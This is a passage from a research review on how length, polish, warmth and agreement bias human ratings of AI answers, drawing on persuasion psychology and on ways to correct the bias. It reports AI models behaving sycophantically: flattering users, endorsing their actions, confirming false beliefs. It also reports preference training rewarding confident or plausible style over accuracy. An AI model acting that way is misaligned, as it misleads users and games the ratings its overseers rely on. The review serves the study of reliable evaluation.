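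Some of the penalty for shortness is reasonable, since a 50-word answer leaves things out. The experts, who were much better at noticing errors, disliked short answers about as much as the crowdworkers did. Unlike the experts, the crowdworkers let length outweigh serious mistakes.

Steyvers and colleagues provide better evidence that length itself can mislead. They varied the explanation given with a language model's answer to a question and asked people how likely the answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, apparently because people treated length as a sign of correctness.

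Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, report a less straightforward pattern. They gave 24 people 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an AI-written analysis and conclusion, and asked whether the AI's response was correct. Eight responses were correct and seven had a planted error. The researchers then grouped the responses by length. Their model of the results gives these estimates of how often people judged correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

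| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI response wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| AI response correct | 71% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 79% (54–93%) |

People did much worse when the AI was wrong, and errors in medium-length responses were apparently the easiest to catch. Friedman and colleagues suggest that there may be a "sweet spot" for length. But they used different questions for the short, medium and long responses. With only seven wrong responses across the three groups, one or two unusually easy questions could explain the better result for medium length.

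The kind of error may matter too. The researchers planted each error in the final conclusion and left the earlier reasoning intact, so an attentive reader could catch it by noticing the mismatch. Some participants did notice a sudden "switch at the end". The mismatch may just have been easier to spot in the medium-length responses. The intervals are wide enough to include a real advantage for medium length, but a fair test would need short, medium and long versions of the same response.

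Observational comparisons are even harder to interpret. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute the preference to ChatGPT's verbose, chatty style. That may be right, but the human answers differed from ChatGPT's in many other ways, and people preferred the human ones most of the time.

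### One rating affecting another

Surface features can also affect accuracy ratings indirectly, through the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this in a separate experiment with 900 outputs, in which they sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that the same model had written for a different request. Such an output is irrelevant, but its facts are no less accurate and it is no more likely to contradict itself.

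Crowdworkers correctly marked these outputs down for relevance. They also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though their instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Irrelevance is a fault of substance rather than style, but the result suggests that a pleasing style could raise accuracy ratings, just as irrelevance lowered them, and that defining accuracy carefully does not fully prevent this.

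Over three rounds, the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* also often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and whether a claim had support. They seemed to rely more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so fatigue, difficulty and the new forms could each have contributed.

Overall quality scores don't show how much weight evaluators give to accuracy. Hosking and colleagues compared the scores from one group of crowdworkers with the errors reported by another. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. This may be partly because refusals are obvious and factual errors take work to find. Crowdworkers agreed more closely on which outputs were refusals (an agreement score of 0.94 out of 1) than on which contained factual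 errors (0.64).

### Agreement and warmth

Most experiments on pleasantness have been about sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 AI models and human advisers responded to people who described something they had done. The models endorsed the person's actions about 50% more often than the humans did, including in some cases involving deception or manipulation.

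Two experiments with a total of 1,604 people tested the effects of sycophantic AI responses. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. People who received sycophantic responses rated them as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

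These ratings may reflect more than a pleasant feeling, because someone who believes "you did nothing wrong" will sincerely consider it better advice than "you owe her an apology." Personal conflicts rarely have a known correct answer that would show which response deserved the higher rating. But the experiments do show that people's ratings of advice about their own behaviour depend considerably on whether the advice takes their side.

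In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) partly separated how chatbot responses felt from what they said. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked to chatbots about political topics. They preferred chatbots that agreed with them and considered those chatbots unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Conversations with sycophantic chatbots also made people's views more extreme and certain.

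The researchers found that the one-sided facts in sycophantic responses changed people's views, while validation, such as telling people that their opinion made sense, made them enjoy the conversation. A developer who measured only enjoyment would therefore be measuring mainly validation, which is close to a pure surface feature, rather than the one-sided selection of facts, which is a flaw in substance.

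Training a language model to be warmer can make it less accurate and more agreeable, though a model could in principle be warm without either change. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer responses and then tested them on factual and medical questions, among others. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models and were more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness.

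This experiment did not measure how evaluators rated the warmer responses, but it shows that pleasantness can become a sign of lower accuracy. An evaluator who favored warmth when choosing between one of these warm models and its original would tend to pick the less accurate model.

### Finished-looking work in everyday use

For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, looked for signs of critical evaluation in ordinary conversations. "Fluency" here means skill in using AI, not ease of reading. The company used a Claude model to record whether people did things such as check facts or clarify their goals in 9,830 conversations from one week. It then compared the 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced finished work, such as code or documents, with the rest.

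People in those conversations were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) and question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points). But they were more likely to clarify their goals (14.7 points), specify a format (14.5 points) and refine the work over several exchanges (9.7 points), so they were not generally less involved.

Anthropic suggests that people may see no need to question work that looks polished and functional, but it also offers two other explanations. The tasks may require less factual precision, as when someone designs a screen layout rather than writing a legal analysis. People may also test the work outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Both are quite likely, particularly for code, where running a program is usually a better check than asking the model to explain itself.

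The index compares conversations with and without finished work, not polished work with rough work, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't record whether anyone accepted an error. Its results are consistent with the idea that polish discourages scrutiny, but the experiments by Wu and Aji and by Hosking and colleagues are much stronger evidence that surface features affect judgments.

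### How preference training can amplify a small bias

An evaluator's slight preference for confident answers may do little harm in a single rating, but it can do more if a developer uses many such ratings in preference training. Suppose raters compare a confident and a hesitant answer that are equally accurate, and choose the confident one 55% of the time. A reward model trained to predict their choices will then score confident answers slightly higher. If training only maximises that score, the trained model will give the confident answer every time.

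Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With the standard penalty, and with an original model that is equally likely to give either answer, the result of ideal training is:

odds of a confident answer = (0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the trained model gives confident answers 55% of the time, which matches the raters' preference exactly. A weaker penalty makes training exaggerate that preference, so the model gives confident answers about 88% of the time when β is 0.1 and about 98% of the time when β is 0.05.

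Training also amplifies a preference for accuracy, so a bias toward surface qualities would matter less if raters reliably noticed errors and cared much more about them. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers did neither. A model can also adopt a confident tone in any answer, but its accuracy is limited by the information it has or can look up. When accuracy is hard to improve, changing the style is therefore an easier way to raise the score.

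Some evidence suggests that RLHF makes models more assertive, but it is incomplete. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, to Command, which was trained on preference scores by a different method. Llama 2 was more assertive at the same level of rated quality. The researchers call this result preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. The largest Command model scored well while sounding relatively modest, which suggests that higher quality does not require more assertiveness.

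Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment was a more direct test, but the bugs that Chandna and colleagues reported make it weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues also cite *Machine Bullshit* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that RLHF makes models favour plausible rhetoric and misleading uses of true statements over factual grounding. That evidence is about how trained models behave, and does not show that a bias towards surface qualities in the ratings caused the behaviour.

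In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does illustrate why sycophancy can be hard to notice. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

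## What effortful thinking does to the influence of feelings

Evaluators who give polished answers too much credit may not be thinking hard enough. If so, prompting them to scrutinize the answers should help by getting them to think harder. Experiments on persuasion, in which people read a message and then give their opinion, partly support this. Extra thought often makes people rely less on simple cues and passing feelings, but under some conditions it makes them rely on these more.

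### Arguments and cues

Two theories of persuasion predict that people rely less on simple cues, such as who wrote a message, when they think harder about it. The *heuristic-systematic model* distinguishes *systematic processing*, in which people carefully examine a message's content, from *heuristic processing*, in which they judge the message by a cue. In an early version of the theory, Chaiken (1980) pointed out that a cue can make people accept a conclusion without changing their opinion of the arguments for it. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model* similarly separates a "central" route to persuasion, through the arguments, from a "peripheral" route, through cues.

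Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann ran a well-known test of the second theory in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. They showed students a magazine advertisement that gave strong or weak arguments for a product and featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. When students were more involved with the product, the quality of the arguments affected their attitudes more and the choice of endorser affected them less. If polish works like a celebrity endorsement, a scrutiny prompt should make evaluators give more weight to accuracy and less to polish, so f would be positive and d negative in the rating formula.

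People who think carefully can also rely less on how easily thoughts come to mind. Schwarz and Clore describe an experiment in which Rothman and Schwarz asked men to recall either a few or many things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. Men with no family history of the disease thought their risk was higher after recalling only a few, apparently because a few examples come to mind easily. Men with a family history, who had more reason to think carefully, went by what they had recalled and thought their risk was higher after recalling many. These men knew their own habits well, though, and had good evidence to use once they stopped relying on ease.

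How hard people think also depends on what they are reading. According to the heuristic-systematic model's *sufficiency principle*, people stop thinking once they feel confident enough for their purpose. Maheswaran and Chaiken found that people with an important task examined a message carefully whether or not the information they received was consistent, while people with an unimportant task did so only when it was inconsistent. A fluent, plausible AI answer rarely looks inconsistent, so an evaluator with little at stake may stop early.

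Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division into two routes. They argue that people treat cues and arguments alike, as evidence for a conclusion. On this view, careful readers in the earlier experiments gave more weight to arguments because arguments took longer to understand than a famous face took to recognize. A cue that was equally hard to work out would also have gained weight. Evaluators who believe that good writing is a sign of good reasoning may therefore study the writing more closely when they try harder, and give it more weight.

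### Thinking hard about unclear evidence

A cue can still sway careful readers if the content is open to interpretation. In Chaiken and Maheswaran's *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), people read a message from a source with high or low credibility. Its arguments were clearly strong, clearly weak or ambiguous. When the task was unimportant, only the source affected people's attitudes, even if the arguments were clearly strong or weak. When the task was important, clear arguments could override the source's influence. But when the arguments were ambiguous, the source affected how these careful readers interpreted them.

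The same could happen with an AI answer. Suppose an answer about a lease tells a tenant that they can "normally" leave early. A reader impressed by its assured tone may take "normally" as a sign of precision, while a reader who dislikes the tone may take it as evasion, even though both are examining the content. If they are prompted to look more closely but aren't given the lease, they may just find more reasons for the view they already hold.

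Feelings can also influence the thoughts that people produce. *Positive Mood and Persuasion* (Petty, Schumann and colleagues, 1993) reports two experiments on this, which are described in *Affect as Information in Persuasion* (Albarracín and Kumkale, 2003). Students read about a foster-care policy in one experiment and watched a commercial for an invented brand of pen in the other. Mood affected students' attitudes whether or not they had much inclination or reason to think. But among those who did, mood also affected how many positive thoughts they had about the message. Mood therefore seems to have influenced the students who thought less directly, and those who thought more partly through their reasoning.

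Joseph Forgas's *affect infusion model* predicts that mood can have more influence when people think harder. *The Role of Affect and Cognition in Processing Messages about Early Diagnosis* summarises its two mechanisms. In the first, people use a feeling as information, as Schwarz and Clore propose. In the second, *affect priming*, a feeling brings to mind related ideas, which affect how people interpret what they read. Priming should matter most when people have to construct a judgment from complex material, because they draw on more of their own ideas.

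Schwarz and Clore doubt that priming explains most effects of mood. They cite an experiment by Johnson and Tversky in which reading about cancer raised people's estimates of the risk of accidents and divorce as much as of cancer. If the mood had worked by bringing related ideas to mind, it should have affected cancer estimates most. The evidence that mood changes careful readers' thoughts is also rather weak. In the 1993 experiments, mood changed their positive thoughts but not their negative ones, and Albarracín and Kumkale list several later experiments in which mood had no significant effect on beliefs about the message.

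However, Schwarz and Clore accept that a feeling could in principle still affect people through priming, even when they are thinking hard and have dismissed the feeling itself. A scrutiny prompt would not easily prevent this. An evaluator might decide to ignore how pleasant an answer was and still overlook its faults, because the pleasant feeling had brought the answer's merits to mind.

### More influence at moderate effort

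Albarracín and Kumkale proposed that thinking harder can either increase or decrease people's reliance on their feelings. People must first notice a feeling as a possible basis for judgment and then decide whether it is relevant, and both steps take some thought. People who hardly think do not notice the feeling, while those who think hard notice it and dismiss it if it has nothing to do with the message. A passing mood should therefore have the most influence on people who think a moderate amount, because they notice it but do not dismiss it.

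To test this, the experimenters put students in a good or bad mood by having them write to a friend about a happy or infuriating experience and then drink cola or bitter tonic water. The students then read a newsletter about whether their university should introduce comprehensive exams. Some had to read it over a loud recording of one student trying to get to know another. The experimenters also told some students that they would have to take the exams themselves, and others that only future students would.

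The first experiment had 162 students and a newsletter in favour of the exams. The second had 164 students and a newsletter against them. The table shows how much more students agreed with the newsletter in a good mood than in a bad one, on a scale from −5 to 5. The last column shows how much more they agreed with strong arguments than weak ones in the first experiment. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

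| Reading conditions | Effect of mood, first experiment | Effect of mood, second experiment | Effect of argument strength, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distraction, personally affected | −1.2* | −0.4 | 1.3* |
| No distraction, not affected | 1.2* | 1.1* | 1.4* |
| Distraction, personally affected | 1.3* | 0.8* | 1.2* |
| Distraction, not affected | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

Mood raised agreement only in the two middle rows, where students had either the opportunity or a personal reason to concentrate, but not both. In a further experiment with 80 students, Albarracín and Kumkale used three levels of distraction instead. Mood made a difference of 0.9 points at the middle level and −0.1 at both the lowest and highest levels.

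The last column suggests that students who thought a moderate amount distinguished strong arguments from weak ones about as well as those who thought the most. Their mood still affected their attitudes, however. In the rating formula, going from little to moderate thought increased the weight of both the substance and the feeling, so f and d were both positive. A scrutiny prompt that had this effect could help evaluators catch more errors while making them more susceptible to how an answer felt. This comparison is only suggestive, because the differences in the effect of argument strength across the four conditions were not statistically significant.

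A third experiment tested the explanation more directly with 140 students, none of whom expected to take the exams. The experimenters told half of them to pay attention to their emotions while reading and to separate their feelings about the newsletter from moods that had other causes. Among undistracted students, mood made a significant difference of 1.3 points without this instruction and no significant difference with it. Among distracted students, mood made almost no difference without the instruction (−0.2 points) but a difference of 1.5 points with it. The instruction apparently made the distracted students notice their mood without enabling them to discount it.

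These results are striking but tentative. Each combination of conditions had only about 7 to 14 students. In the second experiment, the predicted pattern in attitudes narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06), and the pattern in voting intentions was not significant in either of the first two experiments. Albarracín and Kumkale also accept that the most thoughtful students may have concentrated so hard on the newsletter that they never noticed their mood. In the second experiment, a good mood made these students' beliefs about the exams' consequences considerably more favourable to the newsletter's case, which is some evidence for Petty and colleagues' account.

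The questions may have exaggerated the influence of mood. The experimenters measured attitudes by asking students whether voting for the exams made them feel good, made them angry or improved their mood. Feelings are more relevant to these questions than to whether a claim is true, so ratings of an answer's accuracy might show a flatter curve.

### Where a long AI answer fits

Some of the apparent disagreement among the experiments comes from differences in how clear the evidence was and how well people could think about it. Effort gives arguments more weight when readers can tell good ones from bad. When the arguments are ambiguous, careful readers may interpret them to fit a cue or a mood. Readers can also dismiss a feeling that clearly comes from something else, if they have enough attention to spare.

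An evaluator of a long, hard-to-verify AI answer is rarely in the best position on any of these counts. Suppose someone has ten minutes to judge 1,500 words about pension tax and no access to the regulations. They may try hard, but they cannot settle whether the key claims are true, so their evidence is ambiguous, as Chaiken and Maheswaran's was. Ease of reading is also harder to dismiss than the aftertaste of tonic water, because it comes from the answer itself. More effort could lead this evaluator to discount polish, but it could equally lead them to justify trusting it in a more elaborate way.

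A specialist who knows the regulations, or a layperson who has the relevant page open, is in a position much closer to that of the students who had clear arguments to judge. Extra effort should lead these evaluators to give more weight to substance. Telling most evaluators to "think carefully" is therefore likely to help less than telling them the same thing and giving them something to check the answer against.

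The low-effort end of Albarracín and Kumkale's curve probably applies less well to fluency. It implies that careless evaluators would ignore polish, but the hurried crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's experiment penalised bad grammar about as much as major factual errors. People may have to notice a lingering mood before it affects their opinion of exams, whereas they feel how easy a text is simply by reading it. The crowdworkers' ratings fit better with Schwarz and Clore's view that people automatically take their feelings to be about whatever they are attending to. If that view is right, a prompt that raises effort from very low to moderate is less likely to increase the influence of polish than that of mood, though no experiment with AI outputs has tested this.

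### Why scrutiny may not start

Evaluators may also never start examining an answer that is pleasant and easy to read. Schwarz and Clore argue that people use their feelings to judge whether their situation needs attention. A bad mood signals a problem and encourages attention to detail, while a good mood signals that all is well, so people rely on habits and general knowledge.

In *Mood and persuasion: A cognitive response analysis* (1990), Bless and colleagues ran two experiments with 162 female students to test how mood affects careful reading. Sad students changed their minds only if a message had strong arguments. Happy students found strong and weak arguments equally persuasive, unless the experimenters told them to pay attention to the content. Another team found that happy readers also distinguished strong arguments from weak ones when they could read for as long as they liked.

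This is one of the more encouraging results for scrutiny prompts because a simple instruction was enough to make happy readers attend to the substance. It fits Schwarz and Clore's claim that a happy mood makes people less careful by default, but that they can still concentrate when a task calls for it. However, although the instruction increased the influence of good arguments, it may not have reduced the influence of pleasant feelings.

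*Affect and persuasion* reports that a positive mood made people less motivated to examine either the content of a message or the cues around it, so people in a good mood who neglect the content do not necessarily rely on cues. They may also fill gaps from general knowledge. Schwarz and Clore describe an experiment by Bless, Clore and colleagues in which people listened to a story about a restaurant. Happy listeners often thought they had heard about typical restaurant events that the story had not included, but sad listeners did not make this mistake. Similarly, an evaluator in a good mood might think an AI answer included a missing safety warning because such answers usually have one.

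In *Feeling Good and Feeling Truth* (Koch and Forgas, 2012), happy people rated claims as truer when the claims were easy to read, and sad people did not. Schwarz and Clore report a similar result from Ruder and Bless, who found that happy people relied more on how easily examples came to mind, while sad people relied more on the examples themselves. If a friendly AI answer puts readers in a good mood, they could therefore be more influenced by its fluency. This is a conjecture, because the experimenters created these moods beforehand, and one friendly answer may not change a reader's mood much.

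Putting evaluators in a bad mood would not be a reliable remedy, even if it were acceptable. Bohner, Chaiken and Hunyadi, in *The role of mood and message ambiguity in the interplay of heuristic and systematic processing* (1994), gave happy and sad students messages from a highly credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced sad students more than happy ones and biased the sad students' thoughts about the message. Sadness may have made them more careful, but the message contained little for them to evaluate, much as with Chaiken and Maheswaran's careful readers.

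### Making text harder to read

If fluency discourages scrutiny, making a text slightly harder to read might encourage it. In 2007, Alter and colleagues reported that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the problems appeared in a hard-to-read font. They suggested that people take the difficulty as a sign that their first answer may be wrong. If this worked, a developer could improve evaluation by changing the typeface.

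Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the finding. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* mentions a failed attempt by Thompson and colleagues. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer and colleagues, 2015) combined the best-known of the original experiments with 16 attempts to repeat it, and found that harder-to-read fonts had no effect on how many problems people solved. The fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that people reasoned more carefully.

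*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* also reports a new experiment, which found the opposite of the original result. Seventy-six psychology students judged whether the conclusions of 64 short arguments followed logically from their premises. Half the students read the arguments in bold black Courier, and the other half in a smaller, pale grey italic script. Students who read the clear font were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, with a discrimination score of 0.92 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 for those who read the difficult font.

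Half of the conclusions were believable and half were not, so the experiment also tested whether a difficult font makes people rely less on believability, a misleading cue. In both fonts, students accepted believable conclusions more readily than unbelievable ones, whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. The difficult font did not significantly reduce this bias, and the estimated bias was slightly larger than with the clear font. With 38 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction. But on present evidence, making an AI answer unpleasant to read is more likely to waste evaluators' attention than to make them more attentive.

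### When deliberation helps and when it harms

Giving people time to think has a better record than making text hard to read. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, showed headlines to 1,635 people recruited online. Participants first judged each headline quickly while holding other information in memory, then could reconsider with no time limit. After reconsidering, they believed false headlines less, but their belief in true ones did not change.

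Deliberation therefore made people better at telling true from false, not just more sceptical. Bago and colleagues also found that the gap between parties stayed the same, although some researchers had expected people to use the extra time to defend their political side.

Whether this would work for AI answers depends on what people can find out by thinking. A false political headline often conflicts with something the reader knows and can recall after a few seconds of reflection. But a reader with no medical knowledge cannot work out whether a dosage is correct just by thinking about it. The experiment also did not vary how easy the headlines were to read, so it cannot show whether people relied less on fluency.

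Research on repetition comes closer to that question, since repeated claims are easier to process. In its review of earlier work, *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* (Ilis, Ilis et al., 2026) reports that prompting people to consider accuracy can reduce the influence of repetition on how true a claim seems, which would be a negative d. Such prompts may work by leading people to compare a claim with what they already know. If so, they would help least with the answers that evaluators find hardest to judge.

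Thinking about reasons can also make judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams correlated fairly well with the experts' rankings (0.55). Other students first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam, and their ratings barely correlated with the experts' rankings (0.11).

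Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people do not have full access to the causes of their preferences. When asked for reasons, they give ones that are plausible and easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit. For example, a student might mention that a jam is lumpy and rate it lower for that reason, even though the lumps had not affected how much the student enjoyed it.

Judging jam doesn't involve finding factual errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about asking an evaluator to check a calculation. It is more relevant when an evaluator must explain an overall preference between two AI answers. Evaluators can easily mention headings, length and the number of references, but a subtle gap in the reasoning is hard to describe even if they sense it. Asking for reasons could therefore give surface features more weight, especially if the form accepts "clear and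 well organised" as a justification.

Difficulty in finding reasons can also mislead people. Schwarz and Clore cite work by Sanna and Schwarz on asking people how things might have turned out differently, a common remedy for overconfidence. It worked when alternatives came to mind easily but backfired when they didn't, because people took the difficulty as a sign that there were few good ones. An evaluator told to list ten possible errors in an AI answer might struggle after the second and conclude that the answer must be sound. Asking for only one or two would make that mistake less likely.

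## Whether people can correct for a known bias

An evaluator can examine every sentence of an AI answer without asking whether its smooth prose is raising the score. Extra effort alone doesn't reliably remove the influence of a feeling, so psychologists have also tried telling people about a bias and asking them to correct for it.

In 1994, Wilson and Brekke reviewed attempts to correct for *mental contamination*, meaning unwanted judgments that come from mental processes people don't notice or can't control. In a passage that Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* quotes, they report that making people aware of a bias sometimes removed it and sometimes had no effect. In other studies, people corrected too much or too little.

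### What correction requires

According to Wilson and Brekke, people can correct for an unwanted influence only if they notice it, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and are able to adjust their judgment. An evaluator could easily fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Suppose an evaluator is scoring AI answers for accuracy out of 100, and one answer explains how to preserve green beans in jars. The answer is clear, friendly and mostly correct, but it says half an hour in boiling water makes the beans safe to keep in a cupboard. Boiling water doesn't get hot enough to kill the spores that cause botulism, so this advice could be fatal. The evaluator misses the error and gives the answer 75. She would have given the same content 60 if it had been written in plain prose.

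An evaluator has to notice that the prose has affected her score before she can correct it. She can probably tell that the answer reads well, but she may sincerely think she gave it 75 for its accuracy. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's study were also unaware that an instructor's warmth had affected their opinion of his accent.

The evaluator also has to want to correct the score. She may see no need to if she believes that careful writers usually get their facts right, or she may feel she has no time to if she is paid per answer.

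An evaluator who wants to correct for an output's polish needs to know how much it raised her score. She can guess that it did, but she can't tell by how much because she has never seen the plain version. Suppose polish added 15 points. If she takes off 5, the score is still 10 too high, and if she takes off 25, it is 10 too low.

How well an evaluator can correct for an answer's fluency depends on what she knows about the subject. If she knows about preserving food, she can judge an answer on that topic by what it recommends and ignore how it reads. Otherwise she can only lower her rating by an amount that seems fair, and Schwarz says people who correct this way usually overcorrect.

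*Processing Fluency in Education* (Reber and Greifeneder, 2017) describes an experiment that shows how people can judge their performance by what they know instead of how easy it felt. Participants ran on the spot for 15 seconds or two minutes, then rated their performance against the average student's. Those who rarely exercised rated themselves higher after the short run, presumably because it had felt easier. Among regular exercisers, the length of the run made no significant difference. Nobody had warned them that ease could affect their ratings, but they probably had a better idea of how well they could run.

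Correcting perfectly for polish doesn't reveal errors in the content. If the evaluator lowers her score to exactly 60, polish no longer affects it, but she still hasn't noticed the dangerous advice. In the rating formula, she has made d equal to −c and left f at zero. To find the error, she would have to check the claim about boiling water, which she could do without correcting for polish at all.

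The Econlib post suggests that economists would tend to see a mixture of over- and undercorrection as evidence of human rationality, presumably because the errors don't all go in the same direction. This is reasonable for a leaderboard that averages thousands of ratings. If half the evaluators give the bean answer 70 and the other half give it 50, the average is the correct 60. But an editor who asks one evaluator whether to print the advice gets a score that is 10 points off. The errors also might not balance, because evaluators may share a mistaken idea of how much polish affects them.

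### Correcting by one's own theory

Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's *flexible correction model* explains why people so often correct by the wrong amount. According to *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), to correct for a bias people must look for possible biases, find one, have a theory of which way and how strongly it pushes their judgment, and then be motivated and able to adjust for it. Wanting to be accurate may start this process, but often it doesn't, because people concentrating on a message may never think about what else is influencing them.

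The model's main claim is that people correct for the bias they think they have. If they think it is larger than it is, they overcorrect. If they have no bias but think they do, they create one in the opposite direction. If they are wrong about the direction, they make the original bias worse. For example, an evaluator who worries about being unfair to machines might add a few points to a polished AI answer she had already overrated.

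Research on *priming*, in which a recently activated idea influences a later judgment, gives an example of overcorrection. People who have just been reminded of kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. Wilson and Brekke report that when people realised the idea had come to mind for an arbitrary reason, they often corrected in the right direction but too far, rating the stranger as less kind than they would have without the reminder.

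### Ignoring a likable speaker

Petty and colleagues tested whether people can remove the influence of liking someone from their judgments, which is similar to correcting for the pleasantness of an AI answer. In their first experiment, 120 Ohio State University students read an interview with a college official who had worked at a rival, the University of Michigan. He either praised Ohio State's students in comparison with Michigan's or insulted them. The students then read his speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students, which made either four strong arguments or four weak ones. The strong arguments included a rise of more than $4,000 in graduates' starting salaries at colleges with such exams, while the weak ones included the claim that the exams motivated students by making them more anxious.

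Just before the students gave their opinion of the exams, the experimenters told half of them not to let anything outside the speech, such as their opinion of the speaker, influence them. The table shows the average opinions as standardised scores, where zero is the overall average and higher scores are more favourable.

| | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker | Effect of likability |
|---|---|---|---|
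| No instruction | 0.18 | −0.35 | 0.53 |
| Told to ignore the speaker | −0.07 | 0.23 | −0.30 |

Without the instruction, students favoured the exams more when they liked the speaker, although the difference fell short of conventional statistical significance (p < .10). With the instruction, they favoured the exams slightly less when they liked the speaker. This change was significant (p < .01).

Strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones, and by about as much with the instruction as without it. If we treat the speaker's likability as surface and the quality of his arguments as substance, c is 0.53, d is −0.83 and f is about zero. The instruction therefore reduced the influence of likability without making students more sensitive to argument quality. A scrutiny prompt that worked the same way could make ratings fairer without helping evaluators find more errors. But the students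 had already read the speech when they received the instruction, so it could not have made them read more carefully.

All the students had rated the speaker's likability just before this point, so it was fresh in their minds. Some persuasion theorists had predicted that making a cue more noticeable would increase its influence, which would be a good reason not to mention polish to evaluators. The experiment suggests that this risk is smaller if people are told the cue may bias them. Asking evaluators how friendly an answer was, without that warning, might not help.

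### Correcting a bias that isn't there

The second experiment tested whether people who read carefully have already corrected for their feelings. All 56 students read the strong arguments. The experimenters encouraged some students to think hard by telling them the exams might start the following year and giving them only one digit to remember. They told the others the exams might start in ten years and gave them seven digits to remember.

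Among students who weren't told to ignore the speaker, those who thought less rated the exams 12.14 on average when they liked him and 6.00 when they didn't. Those who thought harder rated them 9.00 and 8.43, so they showed almost no bias. If they had already corrected for their feelings, asking them to do so should have changed little.

Instead, both groups responded to the request in much the same way. Averaged across the two groups, students who received the request favoured the exams more when the speaker was dislikable (11.64) than when he was likable (9.29). The careful readers seem to have corrected for a bias they didn't have, and so created the opposite one. This suggests that their earlier concentration had drawn their attention away from the speaker or outweighed his influence, not that they had deliberately adjusted for him.

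The experiment had about seven students in each condition, too few to establish how often this happens. But it raises a concern about warning every evaluator that AI writing is misleadingly smooth. A pharmacist who was already judging an answer by whether its doses were correct might start marking it down for being well written.

People's reports of their own efforts are also unreliable. Students who had not received the instruction still reported trying to ignore the speaker, averaging 6.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.2 for those who had. Yet the students without the instruction who had thought less about the speech were strongly influenced by the speaker.

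Halfway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team. Petty and colleagues separately analysed the students tested after the game and found that the instruction had no effect on them. These students also reported making less effort to ignore the speaker, averaging 4.9, compared with 7.5 for those tested before the game. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a very strong feeling, perhaps because it seems justified.

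The bias from strongly liking an answer might be equally hard to correct. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people considered chatbots unbiased when the chatbots agreed with them. Someone who thinks an answer agrees with them because it is right has no obvious reason to discount the pleasure it gives them.

Neither of Petty and colleagues' experiments shows that people can correct for liking. In both, the instruction significantly raised opinions of the exams when the speaker was dislikable, but did not significantly lower them when he was likable. The students may have thought that disliking him was the more serious bias, or felt a stronger duty to be fair to someone who had insulted them. Similarly, in Schwarz and Clore's early experiments, pointing out a cause of people's moods changed only the influence of bad moods. The evidence that a warning would make people less generous towards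 a pleasant AI answer is therefore weaker than the overall result suggests.

### Forewarning about halo effects

Correcting an overall opinion doesn't necessarily correct the ratings of separate qualities. At the end of the first experiment, the students also rated the quality of the speaker's arguments on an 11-point scale. Those who had read the friendly interview gave an average of 6.90, and those who had read the insulting one gave 6.00, although the speeches were the same. Telling students to ignore the speaker made no detectable difference to this halo effect.

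The students may have forgotten the instruction after answering several other questions, or thought it applied only to their opinion of the exams. An experiment of this size could also easily have missed a modest reduction. But in 1981, Wetzel, Wilson and Kort tested whether warning people about the halo effect would protect them from it, and their paper's subtitle, *Forewarned Is Not Forearmed*, suggests that it did not.

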